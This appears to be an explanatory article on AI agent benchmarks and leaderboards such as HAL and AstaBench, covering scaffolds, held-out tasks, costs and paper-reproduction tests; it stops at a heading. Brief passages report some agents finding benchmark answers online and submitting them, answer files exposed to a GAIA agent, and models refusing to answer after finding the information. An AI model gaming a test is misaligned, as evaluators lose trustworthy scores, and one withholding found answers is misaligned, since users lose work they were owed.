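# Agent leaderboards, held-out test sets and automated paper reproduction

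## What agent benchmarks and leaderboards measure

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act in steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Agents fix bugs in code, fill in online forms, handle customer-service requests and rerun scientific analyses. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well agents do such work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with an instruction, an environment to work in and a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks agents by their scores on one or more benchmarks. Some benchmarks take their tasks from published research. The agent receives a scientific paper, sometimes with its code and data, and must reproduce the paper's results.

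### One task, from instruction to score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, uses a hypothetical coding task to show the parts of such a test. The agent is told to fix a security flaw that lets someone bypass a login system by leaving the password field empty.

The harness is the software that runs the test. It gives the agent the instruction and the tools, records every step and scores the result at the end. The model can only produce text, so a scaffold of prompts, tools and control logic connects it to the environment and turns its text into actions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the task description, standing instructions, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. If the model replies with a request to use a tool, such as one to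 open the file that checks passwords, the scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the next prompt. It also handles garbled replies, shortens the record when it grows too long, and ends the run after some number of steps. In a good run of the login task, the agent would read the relevant files, edit one of them and run the tests.

In the grading step, two automated tests check that the login system now rejects an empty password and a missing one. Anthropic's example includes other checks to show the range of what is possible: whether the security log records a blocked login, whether standard code-scanning programs find errors, and how a second language model rates the code's quality against written criteria. Most real coding benchmarks use only the automated tests and perhaps the quality rating. The harness also records the number of steps, the time, and the number of tokens,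 which are the word fragments that models take in and produce and that providers charge for.

A rollout is one attempt by one agent at one task. Model outputs vary between runs, so an agent can solve a task in one rollout and fail it in the next, and careful evaluators run several rollouts per task. An agent's accuracy on a benchmark is the share of tasks it solves. To fill a leaderboard, evaluators test other agents in the same way, and some also use other benchmarks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) varied the model, the scaffold and the benchmark, which took 21,730 rollouts.

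Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that the literature treats "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" as synonyms. Zhang and colleagues use "harness" to mean the scaffold, while Anthropic distinguishes an "evaluation harness", which runs the test, from an "agent harness", which is the scaffold.

### How testing an agent differs from testing a model's answers

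In most earlier tests of language models, the model answered each question in a single exchange, and a program compared the answer with a key. An agent may use hundreds of thousands of tokens on one task, and an early mistake, such as misreading a file, carries over into everything that follows.

The environment also changes while the agent works in it, sometimes in ways that the benchmark's designers did not foresee. The order of tasks can therefore affect the results, unlike the order of questions on an exam. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of well-known websites. Its copy of Reddit limits how often a user can post, so agents are much more likely to fail the posting tasks if the harness runs them one after another.

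Agent tasks often have several acceptable outcomes, so graders check the state of the environment when the agent stops. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. This is a better check than matching words, but it can still be wrong. On a flight-booking problem in the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure. Anthropic advises evaluators to suspect the task first when a capable model fails it in every one of many rollouts.

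An agent's accuracy figure is incomplete without its cost. Costs vary far more for agents than for single answers. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 to run one agent and $1,577 to run another, and the two agents' accuracy differed by two percentage points. Developers can also raise accuracy by spending more. When an agent can check its own answer, as with programming problems that come with example tests, the developer can have the model try again until an answer passes.

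A leaderboard score reflects both the model and the scaffold it runs in. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of the six leading models in the standardized scaffold.

How well a scaffold works depends on the model. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 39 tasks that involve rerunning scientific code. It solved 94.9% of them in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding scaffold, and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, which researchers had built for this kind of task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in CORE-Agent. A reader who saw only the CORE-Agent results would conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 was about twice as good as GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4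 missed only two tasks in Codex CLI.

Some reported scaffold effects rest on very few tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tests three models in four scaffolds on the same 15 customer-service tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, or four of the 15 tasks. But the noise from running each task only once was about 0.133, or two tasks, so the experiment gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

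Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the choice of scaffold often matters at least as much as the choice of model. The best evidence on how widely this holds comes from Hardy and colleagues, who analysed 22 benchmarks. For each, they estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the models or agents being ranked. Rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark. A leaderboard can therefore be good evidence that one complete agent beats another without showing which of the two models is stronger. The upper end of the range for models also suggests that Zhang and colleagues' claim does not hold on every benchmark, since on some the order of the models holds up fairly well when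 the scaffold changes.

### Public tasks, held-out tasks and shortcuts

Anyone can read the tasks in a public test set, including the people who build agents. A benchmark's designers keep the tasks in a held-out test set hidden from agent builders, so that nobody can tune an agent to them.

Benchmark designers hold tasks back because agents can overfit, meaning they do well on the particular tasks in the test without having the general ability those tasks are meant to measure. This can happen without any intent to cheat. Nadgir and colleagues describe how developers look at where their agent failed, then adjust prompts, time limits and error-recovery rules, and some of these changes help only on that benchmark. Contamination is a related problem, in which test tasks or their answers appear in the model's training data. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al.) considers overfitting more serious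 than contamination for agents, because a developer can write knowledge of the test straight into the scaffold. Many agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, and a table of stored answers could in principle score 100% on them.

A shortcut is a way to score on a task without doing the work the task is meant to test. For example, some agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found a benchmark's answers online and submitted them. Shortcuts and overfitting both lower a benchmark's construct validity, which is how well its score measures the intended ability.

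### Three ways of checking a published result

Benchmarks built on scientific papers differ in what they give the agent, and their usual names cause a lot of confusion.

In computational reproduction, an agent must use a paper's code and data to obtain its results again. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on this task with 90 papers. In the hardest form of the task, the agent must install the software the code depends on, work out which command to run, and find the right numbers in the output. This can be difficult even for people, because authors often don't record which software versions they used. Success shows that the code still produces its output, but not that the analysis was sound or even that the numbers printed in the paper are correct.

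Replication from scratch means reproducing a paper's results with new code, working from the paper alone. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 20 machine-learning papers and barred them from looking at the authors' code. Success on such a test depends on the quality of the paper as well as on the agent, because even a competent programmer can fail if the text omits a detail. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) had agents rebuild the analyses of 48 social-science papers from the original data and descriptions of the methods. Human reviewers had already confirmed that the authors' code reproduced the published results for all 48. When the agents' numbers differed from the published ones, the most common cause was that the paper had not fully specified what its authors did.

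Rebuilding a paper's work is usually much harder for agents than rerunning it. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning papers, the strongest agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models. It reproduced 27% where it had to train the model first and 12% where there was no code, and the best result by any agent on that last group was 15%.

When a claim is tested on new data, the published result may turn out to be wrong. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) collects 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tested on new data. Of these, 20 met the criteria for a successful replication and 19 did not. An agent that reports a failed replication may therefore be right, whereas in the other two kinds of test an agent fails if it does not reproduce the original result.

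The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and methods, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. Rebuilding an analysis from the paper fits neither definition neatly, since the data may be the same while the code is new. Starace and colleagues call it "replication", while Kohler and colleagues call it a form of reproducibility because the data have not changed. Nguyen and colleagues list Starace and colleagues' own benchmark, PaperBench, under "reproducibility". Because usage varies, the materials an agent was given are a better guide to what a benchmark tests than the label.

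### Who uses the scores

Model developers use agent benchmarks to check whether a change in training helped and to present new models to the public. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. People who build scaffolds use the same benchmarks to guide their work, with mixed success. Mullen and Gunderman (2026) of Google write in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* that developers often see an overall score move by a few percentage points and cannot tell why.

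Companies that buy agents or build products on them want to know which system to use for a particular job at a particular price. *About HAL*, from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, says it is unclear what to make of an agent that is 1% more accurate but costs ten times as much. Because a score measures the model and scaffold together, buyers can rely on it if they intend to use the same combination, but developers can't attribute it to the model alone.

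AI laboratories also need to judge whether a model could automate AI research, which might speed up progress beyond what their safety measures can handle. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also includes automated AI research among its pre-release tests. Starace and colleagues proposed PaperBench as one measure for such assessments at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, since an agent that can reproduce recent machine-learning papers unaided is doing a substantial part of a researcher's job. If a poor scaffold makes a model look less capable than it is, a laboratory may release it with too few safeguards, while a score inflated by overfitting can lead to precautions that the model does not yet need.

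## How one harness runs many agents on many benchmarks

Scores are only useful for these purposes if they are comparable, and in 2024 many were not. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues examined agents from five papers on two popular benchmarks, HumanEval and WebArena, and found at least one fault in each paper's evaluation.

HumanEval consists of 164 short programming problems and was designed for language models that simply write out an answer. Agents tested on it also need example tests to check their programs and retry. Three of the problems have no example tests, so each group of developers improvised. Reflexion's developers dropped the three problems without reporting it. LATS's developers dropped the same three and a fourth, which had caused an error during scoring. LDB's developers kept all 164 and wrote the missing tests themselves. The website PapersWithCode nevertheless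 ranked LATS and LDB in one table with standalone language models.

LATS also had a scoring fault. For some problems its developers checked the agent's programs against only part of HumanEval's tests, so wrong programs could pass. This added about three percentage points to its accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues then ran each agent five times on all 164 problems:

| Agent | Reported accuracy | Mean of five reruns | Range of reruns |
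|---|---|---|---|
| LDB, starting from Reflexion's programs | 95.1% | 88.9% | 86.6–91.5% |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 94.4% | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 91.0% | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% |
| LDB with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 89.6% | 91.0% | 89.0–92.1% |
| GPT-4 alone, as reported in the LDB paper | 75.0% | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% |

The last row matters most. According to the LDB paper, its best agent beat plain GPT-4 by 20 points. In the reruns, plain GPT-4 did about as well as that agent, so most of the scaffold's apparent benefit came from a baseline score that was far too low. The paper also said that GPT-3.5 wrote the programs this version of LDB started from, but GPT-4 wrote them.

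On WebArena, the leading agent at the time was STeP, which reported 35.8% accuracy. Its developers left out 8 of the benchmark's 812 tasks for reasons that Kapoor and colleagues could not establish. WebArena's copy of Reddit also limits posting, which makes results depend on the order of tasks. The limit affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks in STeP's evaluation, but only 2 in the evaluation by WebArena's designers. In one of STeP's logs, the agent tried to ask a Pittsburgh forum where to practise driving. The site refused the post and the agent stopped, correctly citing the limit, but the log recorded a success. The posting limit lowers an agent's score and this kind of scoring error raises it, so the 35.8% could be too high or too low.

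Kapoor and colleagues put most of the responsibility on benchmark designers. Agent developers often had to write their own scoring scripts because the official script did not fit their agent's design or had bugs.

### How HAL runs an evaluation

The same Princeton group then built a shared harness and ran the agents itself to produce HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Common test environments are older than language models. In 2013 the Arcade Learning Environment gave researchers one interface to hundreds of Atari games, and projects such as HELM later standardized the testing of language models. Kapoor and colleagues compared HAL with six earlier agent leaderboards and found that none varied models, scaffolds and benchmarks together, and only one fully compared costs.

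HAL separates the agent from the benchmark. The benchmark supplies the tasks, any files they need, the time limits and the scoring procedure. The agent only has to provide a Python function, `run(input)`, which receives tasks labelled with identifiers and returns an answer for each one. The scaffold determines what happens inside the function. The agent's developers therefore don't write the scoring code, and the same agent can run on a second benchmark without a new harness.

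A single command starts an evaluation, which then goes through these steps:

1. The harness sets up an isolated environment for each task and copies in the task's files and the agent's code.
2. It calls the agent's `run` function and stops the agent if the benchmark's time limit runs out.
3. While the agent works, a logging tool called Weave records every call to a model, including its settings and the number of tokens, and labels it with the task's identifier.
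4. The harness copies the answer and the logs back, then deletes the environment so that it stops costing money.
5. The benchmark's scoring procedure checks the answers against the correct ones.
6. The harness combines accuracy and cost over all the tasks and sends the results to the public leaderboard.

The environment can take three forms. Developers debugging an agent can run it directly on their own computer, with no isolation. For a moderate number of tasks, they can use Docker containers, which are isolated software environments that share one machine. For large evaluations, the harness runs tasks on virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with graphics processors where a task needs them. It can run hundreds of these machines at once, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours. Each task run in a container or virtual machine gets its own, so files left behind by one task can't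 affect the next.

The harness calculates costs by multiplying the token counts in the logs by each provider's prices. The published figures use prices from 24 September 2025, and users can enter newer ones. The figures for one scaffold, SWE-Agent, are too high because it reuses parts of earlier prompts at a discount, but HAL counts those parts at full price.

HAL also publishes the complete logs, so other researchers can check how an agent reached its answers. The leaderboard's website, Princeton University's *HAL*, encrypts them to prevent contamination from automated scraping.

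Agents and benchmarks are not fully separate in HAL. The tasks in AssistantBench, one of its benchmarks, include an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this instruction belongs in the scaffold, because some models follow it so strictly that they refuse to answer even after finding the right information. A low score on AssistantBench can therefore result from either caution or failure to find the answer.

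### Nine benchmarks, nine models and their scaffolds

To choose benchmarks, the HAL team surveyed 30 of them in five domains and looked for high construct validity. It left out cybersecurity because those benchmarks were difficult to connect to the harness. Nine benchmarks in four domains remained:

| Domain | Benchmark | What the agent must do | Scaffolds in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | Online Mind2Web | Carry out tasks on websites, such as filtering a shop's products | Browser-Use, SeeAct |
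| | AssistantBench | Answer questions that take a person several minutes of browsing | Browser-Use |
| | GAIA | Answer complex questions by searching the web and reasoning | Open Deep Research |
| Scientific research | CORE-Bench Hard | Rerun a paper's code and report the results | CORE-Agent, HAL Generalist |
| | ScienceAgentBench | Analyse and plot scientific data | SAB Self-Debug |
| | SciCode | Write code for scientific algorithms | SciCode Tool Calling |
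| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix real problems reported in software projects | SWE-Agent, HAL Generalist |
| | USACO | Solve competitive programming problems | USACO Episodic + Semantic |
| Customer service | TAU-bench Airline | Handle airline customers' requests using a database | HAL Generalist |

Most of these scaffolds come from earlier work and suit one kind of task. The team built its own scaffold, the HAL Generalist, to work on several benchmarks. It can search the web, read pages, run Python and command-line programs, edit files and query a second model about images. It makes a new plan every four steps and stops after 200 steps.

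The nine models ranged in price from Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 per million input tokens, to Claude Opus 4.1, at $15. The team ran three of them at two levels of reasoning effort, which made 12 configurations.

Before HAL, there was little basis for comparing these models as agents. Only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the models in the same scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues found no earlier results on AssistantBench for any of the 12 configurations. On SciCode, other groups had tested nine of the 12 only as language models without tools. GAIA had more than 20 entries for Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone, but its results were hard to use because nearly all of those entries used different scaffolds, and other models were tested in still others.

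HAL's own coverage also has gaps, since its analysis includes only 142 of the possible combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. As the table shows, only three benchmarks have more than one scaffold, so HAL's conclusions about scaffolds are based on those three. TAU-bench Airline would have been a fourth, but the team discarded its other scaffold after finding test tasks in the scaffold's prompts. Because of the cost, the team also ran Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web.

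HAL uses only 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 33 of the 214 in AssistantBench, where a single task changes an agent's score by three percentage points. The team ran most combinations only once, so small differences between agents may be due to chance. For GAIA and AssistantBench, it used public tasks, while the official leaderboards use private ones.

### What a shared harness cannot control

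HAL runs the scaffold and the scoring on its own machines, but it accesses the models through companies that can change them at any time. When DeepSeek released a new version of its R1 model in May 2025, the hosting company Together AI began serving it the same day under the old version's name. An evaluator who ran half an experiment before the switch and half after would have tested two models without knowing. HAL lists the two versions separately in its CORE-Bench Hard results. With the generalist scaffold, the January version solved one of the 45 papers and the May version solved four. Those numbers are too small to show how much better the new version was, but the two were clearly not interchangeable.

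The precision of a model can also vary from one call to the next. Providers often store a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, with fewer digits to save memory, which can change its answers. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, could by default send one call to a 4-bit copy of a model and the next to an 8-bit copy without telling the user.

Other changes break the software outright. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed a setting called `stop` that many scaffolds relied on, and those scaffolds failed until their developers rewrote them. HAL sends its requests through LiteLLM, a library that gives models from different companies a common interface. LiteLLM allowed reasoning settings only for OpenAI models whose names looked like "o3" or "o4-mini". GPT-5's name didn't fit this pattern, so the team could not use its reasoning settings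 until the library changed. Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by freezing their software at one version, but then they can't easily test new models.

Settings with the same name can mean different things for different models. LiteLLM translates "high" reasoning effort into a budget of 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI does not disclose what "high" means for its own. Identical conditions may also suit one company's models better than another's. HAL used an older OpenAI interface for all OpenAI models, although a newer one can give better results on some tasks.

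When a harness runs many tasks at once, each agent has its own machine, but all the agents share one account with the model's provider, which limits how many requests the account can make. If an agent hits the limit and its scaffold neither retries nor reports the error, the harness records a wrong answer. A similar problem occurred with WebArena's copy of Reddit, though that limit did not come from the model's provider.

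Parallel runs also make the timing data unreliable, because an agent's time depends partly on how long its virtual machine takes to start, how busy the network is and how many other agents are calling the same model. To measure speed properly, Kapoor and colleagues would have to run tasks one after another, which would take weeks. They plan to do this for a small sample. Until then, buyers can use HAL to see what an agent costs but not how long a customer would wait for it.

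A mistake in a shared harness can also affect many results. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a later project by members of the HAL team, reports an audit of the HAL Generalist scaffold on GAIA. Each task came with a file that held both the question and the correct answer. The harness passed only the question to the agent, but the agent could open the folder where the file was stored. Other faults made the tasks harder than intended. The agent failed every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet because a piece of software was missing, and it had a function for reading files in restricted folders but none for writing them. The team has since fixed these faults, but the three highest GAIA scores on HAL's website, from 68.5% to 74.5%, all come from this scaffold. Unless the team has rerun them since the audit, they may be too high because of the exposed answers or too low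 because of the broken tools.

### How current HAL's results are

HAL's main leaderboard is out of date. In November 2026 Princeton University listed 26,597 rollouts on the site, up from 21,730 in the paper, but the team had posted a notice that it had paused adding new models. Among the top three agents on each benchmark, the newest model was Claude Opus 4.5, which the team tested in late November 2025. On six of the nine benchmarks, the leading agent used a model from August 2025 or earlier.

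Before the slowdown, the team added Online Mind2Web and ScienceAgentBench within about a week in September 2025, according to posts in Princeton University's *Insights*. On 3 December 2025 it declared CORE-Bench solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in a new scaffold. The team then turned from accuracy to reliability, which includes whether an agent gets the same result each time it tries a task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sets out this approach.

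The reliability results are more recent but much narrower, covering 15 agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but Princeton University notes that the team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. For most of the nine benchmarks, HAL is therefore a good source on how models and scaffolds compared in 2025, but it is of little help in choosing an agent in late 2026.

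### AstaBench, a suite for scientific agents

AstaBench tests agents on a single field, scientific research, in more depth. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released it in August 2025. It has more than 2,400 problems in four categories: finding and understanding scientific papers, writing and running code, analysing data, and carrying out a research project from start to finish. Ai2 publishes the evaluation software, the tools and a large collection of ready-made agents. It built the suite on Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

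Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) gives results for six models from April 2026, about five months newer than the latest model at the top of HAL's tables. All six ran in ReAct, a simple scaffold in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools:

| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.6% |
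| GPT-5.4 | 46.5% |

Using one scaffold throughout makes the models easier to compare than on HAL, where the scaffold usually changes with the benchmark. But the ranking might differ with another scaffold.

Ai2 also enters its own agent, Asta v0, which passes each problem to a specialized sub-agent. It had the highest score in August 2025, at about 53%. By April 2026, three Claude models running in the much simpler ReAct scaffold had overtaken it.

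The models' results differ widely between categories, which the overall scores don't show. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models in coding and data analysis, and narrowly beat the top Claude model in understanding the literature. Claude Opus 4.7 came first overall because of its lead in end-to-end research. That category includes E2E-Bench-Hard, in which an agent must turn a research idea into working code and a written report. In the 2025 results, the best agent often completed 60–70% of the required steps but finished only 3% of the tasks without a fault.

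AstaBench reports the average cost per problem, whereas HAL reports the cost of running a whole benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $3.54 per problem and GPT-5.5 cost $1.61. Opus 4.7 cost about 62% more than Opus 4.6 and scored 2.7 points higher. Part of the increase in cost probably comes from the newer model's tokenizer, which can produce up to 35% more tokens for the same text. Ai2 warns against reading these figures as a comparison of the companies' prices, because they also depend on the scaffold and on how many times the agent calls the model.

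AstaBench uses language models to grade some of its tasks. The companies behind two of these judges withdrew them, so Ai2 had to switch to newer versions. The new judge for end-to-end research is stricter about made-up results and unfinished code, so Ai2 regraded the earlier entries to keep the leaderboard consistent. This judge is a Claude model, which Ai2 notes as a caveat to Claude Opus 4.7's lead in that category. The caveat also applies to Opus 4.7's first place overall, which depends on its end-to-end research score.

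## How agents are compared on accuracy, cost and reliability

A leaderboard that ranks agents only by accuracy rewards developers for spending more money, for instance on repeated attempts at each task. AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, solved almost no problems on the first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues note that it solved over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem and over 30% with a million.

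### Simple retrying matched elaborate agents

In their 2024 study of HumanEval, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether elaborate scaffolds do any better than retrying. The scaffolds they reran each had a method for improving on a failed program. LDB debugs it, LATS explores alternative versions, and Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before trying again. The team compared them with three simple baselines:

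- Retry asks GPT-4 for a program and runs the example tests. If the program fails, it asks again, up to five times in all.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5. Later attempts are therefore more likely to differ from the first.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B. If the program fails the example tests, it moves on to GPT-3.5, then Llama-3 70B, then GPT-4.

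Both figures are averages over five runs, and the costs are for the whole benchmark at April 2024 prices:

| Agent | Mean accuracy | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB with GPT-3.5 | 80.2% | $0.63 |

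Warming did as well as the best elaborate agent at less than half the cost. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and was less accurate. Escalation beat the GPT-3.5 version of LDB at under half its cost. Newer models' training data might have included more of HumanEval, so the team repeated the experiment with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The results were similar, and LATS cost $360 in the repeat.

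Developers had credited planning, reflection and debugging for their agents' scores, but they had not compared these techniques with simply retrying. The study therefore left no evidence that the techniques help on HumanEval, though it did not show that they are useless. GPT-4 alone solved about 90% of the problems, so a scaffold could improve the score only slightly. Kapoor and colleagues think the techniques might still help on harder programming tasks.

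Developers who measure cost can also try to reduce it. On HotPotQA, a test of questions whose answers draw on several documents, the same team searched for prompts that were both accurate and short. This cut the cost per question by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3 70B, at similar accuracy. The search cost a few dollars, which the savings covered after about 1,350 questions.

### The Pareto frontier

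An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no alternative beats its accuracy at the same or lower cost. The alternatives include mixtures of agents, because someone with many tasks can send some to one agent and the rest to another. Consider four invented agents:

| Agent | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 20% |
| B | $30 | 32% |
| C | $50 | 36% |
| D | $100 | 50% |

C is off the frontier because a user could get higher expected accuracy for the same average cost by picking at random between B and D for each task, with a 5/7 chance of picking B. The average cost would be 5/7 × $30 + 2/7 × $100 = $50, the same as C. The expected accuracy would be 5/7 × 32% + 2/7 × 50%, or about 37%, compared with 36% for C. Comparing the agents in pairs would not rule any of them out, because each is more accurate than all the cheaper ones.

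On a chart of accuracy against cost, mixtures of B and D lie on the straight line between them, and C is just below that line. This is why Kapoor and colleagues draw the frontier as the upper edge of a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. Along that edge, the cost of each extra percentage point of accuracy rises from about $1.67 between A and B to $3.89 between B and D.

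In the HumanEval results, GPT-4 alone is off the frontier for the same reason as C. A mixture of escalation and warming would solve about 91% of the problems at the same average cost of $1.93, while GPT-4 alone solves 89.6%.

For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues also include the option of using no agent, which costs nothing and solves nothing. This can rule out even the cheapest agent, because using a better agent on only some of the tasks can solve more for the same money. On AssistantBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 2.6% of the tasks for $2.18, while o4-mini at low reasoning effort solved 28.1% for $9.22. Giving o4-mini about a quarter of the tasks and skipping the rest would also cost $2.18 and solve about 6.6% of all the tasks.

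Mixing B and D only makes sense for someone with many tasks. A user with one important task gets either B or D, and might reasonably prefer C to a random choice between them.

### What HAL found in 2025

Newer models have since replaced those tested in HAL's paper, but the paper remains the broadest comparison of agents' costs. The most expensive model run on a benchmark was on the frontier of accuracy and cost for only one of the nine benchmarks (Claude Opus 4.1 on CORE-Bench Hard). On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a given benchmark's frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, for seven benchmarks, followed by GPT-5 and low-effort o4-mini with four each, while DeepSeek R1 was never on it.

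Gemini 2.0 Flash's record was largely due to its low price. On USACO it solved 27.0% of the problems for $1.46, while GPT-5 solved 69.7% for $64.13. Both were on the frontier, but the cheaper agent would not suit someone who needs most of the problems solved. The frontier excludes agents with poor accuracy for their cost, but users still have to decide how much they will pay for higher accuracy.

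Kapoor and colleagues also compared models at two levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much text a model may produce while reasoning before it acts. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more effort gave equal or lower accuracy. With more effort, o4-mini's accuracy on USACO rose from 30.9% to 58.0%, while Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy on TAU-bench Airline fell from 54% to 32%. The count is good evidence that extra reasoning did not reliably help these agents. It is weak evidence that extra reasoning harmed them, because most of the scores come from single runs and some comparisons were ties.

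Scaffolds had large effects on both cost and accuracy. The $171 and $1,577 runs on Online Mind2Web, which differed by about two percentage points in accuracy, were GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use. That pair differs in both model and scaffold, so it can't show what the scaffold did. Pairs with the same model are more useful:

| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
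| GPT-5 | 42.3%, $171 | 32.0%, $736 |
| o3 | 39.0%, $259 | 29.0%, $372 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3%, $271 | 36.3%, $237 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7%, $246 | 40.0%, $1,577 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3%, $292 | 38.3%, $926 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7%, $5 | 29.0%, $9 |

SeeAct was more accurate and much cheaper than Browser-Use with GPT-5. With Claude Sonnet 4, Browser-Use was 3.3 points more accurate but cost more than six times as much. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that Claude models do better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models in SeeAct. GPT-4.1 is an exception, since it was cheaper and more accurate in Browser-Use.

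Specialized scaffolds usually beat the HAL Generalist. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, they beat it for 11 of 12 model configurations. With o4-mini at low reasoning effort, SWE-Agent solved 54% of the tasks and the generalist solved 6%. The generalist was usually cheaper, partly because HAL overstates SWE-Agent's costs.

A more complex scaffold was not always worth the extra cost. On SciCode, o3 solved six of 65 problems for $111.11 in a scaffold that let it run code and search Wikipedia. Low-effort o4-mini also solved six, for $1.74, in a scaffold that just asked for the answer. The tools seem to have helped o3, which solved three problems without them, but o4-mini did worse with them, solving only three. Differences this small could easily be chance.

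### Dollars or tokens

Evaluators disagree about how to measure cost. Those who favor dollars argue that buyers pay in dollars and that substitutes can mislead them. Kapoor and colleagues cite a chart that the model developer Mistral used to promote a new model. The chart used active parameters, the parameters a model uses to process each token, as a stand-in for cost. It made Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B appear to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one hosting company charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B.

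The argument against measuring cost in dollars is that prices can change while the agents stay the same. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release, which could move an agent that uses it onto the frontier even if the agent performs no better. Large companies can also charge less because of their scale, so a low price is weak evidence that a model is well designed.

HAL's results depend on whether agents are compared by token use or by dollar cost. Kapoor and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.1 on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when they measured token use, but for only one when they measured dollar cost. The model used few tokens for its accuracy, but its input tokens cost 12 times as much as GPT-5's, and its output tokens 7.5 times as much.

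Comparing agents by token count can also mislead. A token from a large model generally takes more computation than one from a small model, and models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 do.

Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that the right measure of cost depends on the question being asked. Researchers who want to know whether a model's design has improved need a measure that stays fixed, while buyers need current prices. Leaderboards can serve both by publishing input and output token counts alongside dollar costs, so that anyone can recalculate the costs when prices change.

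Even an accurate dollar figure can mislead if a benchmark uses a model differently from how people use it. NovelQA, a test of questions about novels, has a model read a whole novel and then answer all the questions about it at once. Kapoor and colleagues compared this with a system that looks up only the relevant passages. Both were about 68% accurate, and looking up passages cost about half as much. But readers usually ask one question at a time, and the model would have to process the whole novel again for each one. In that setting, looking up passages was more than 20 times cheaper.

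### How much of a lead is chance

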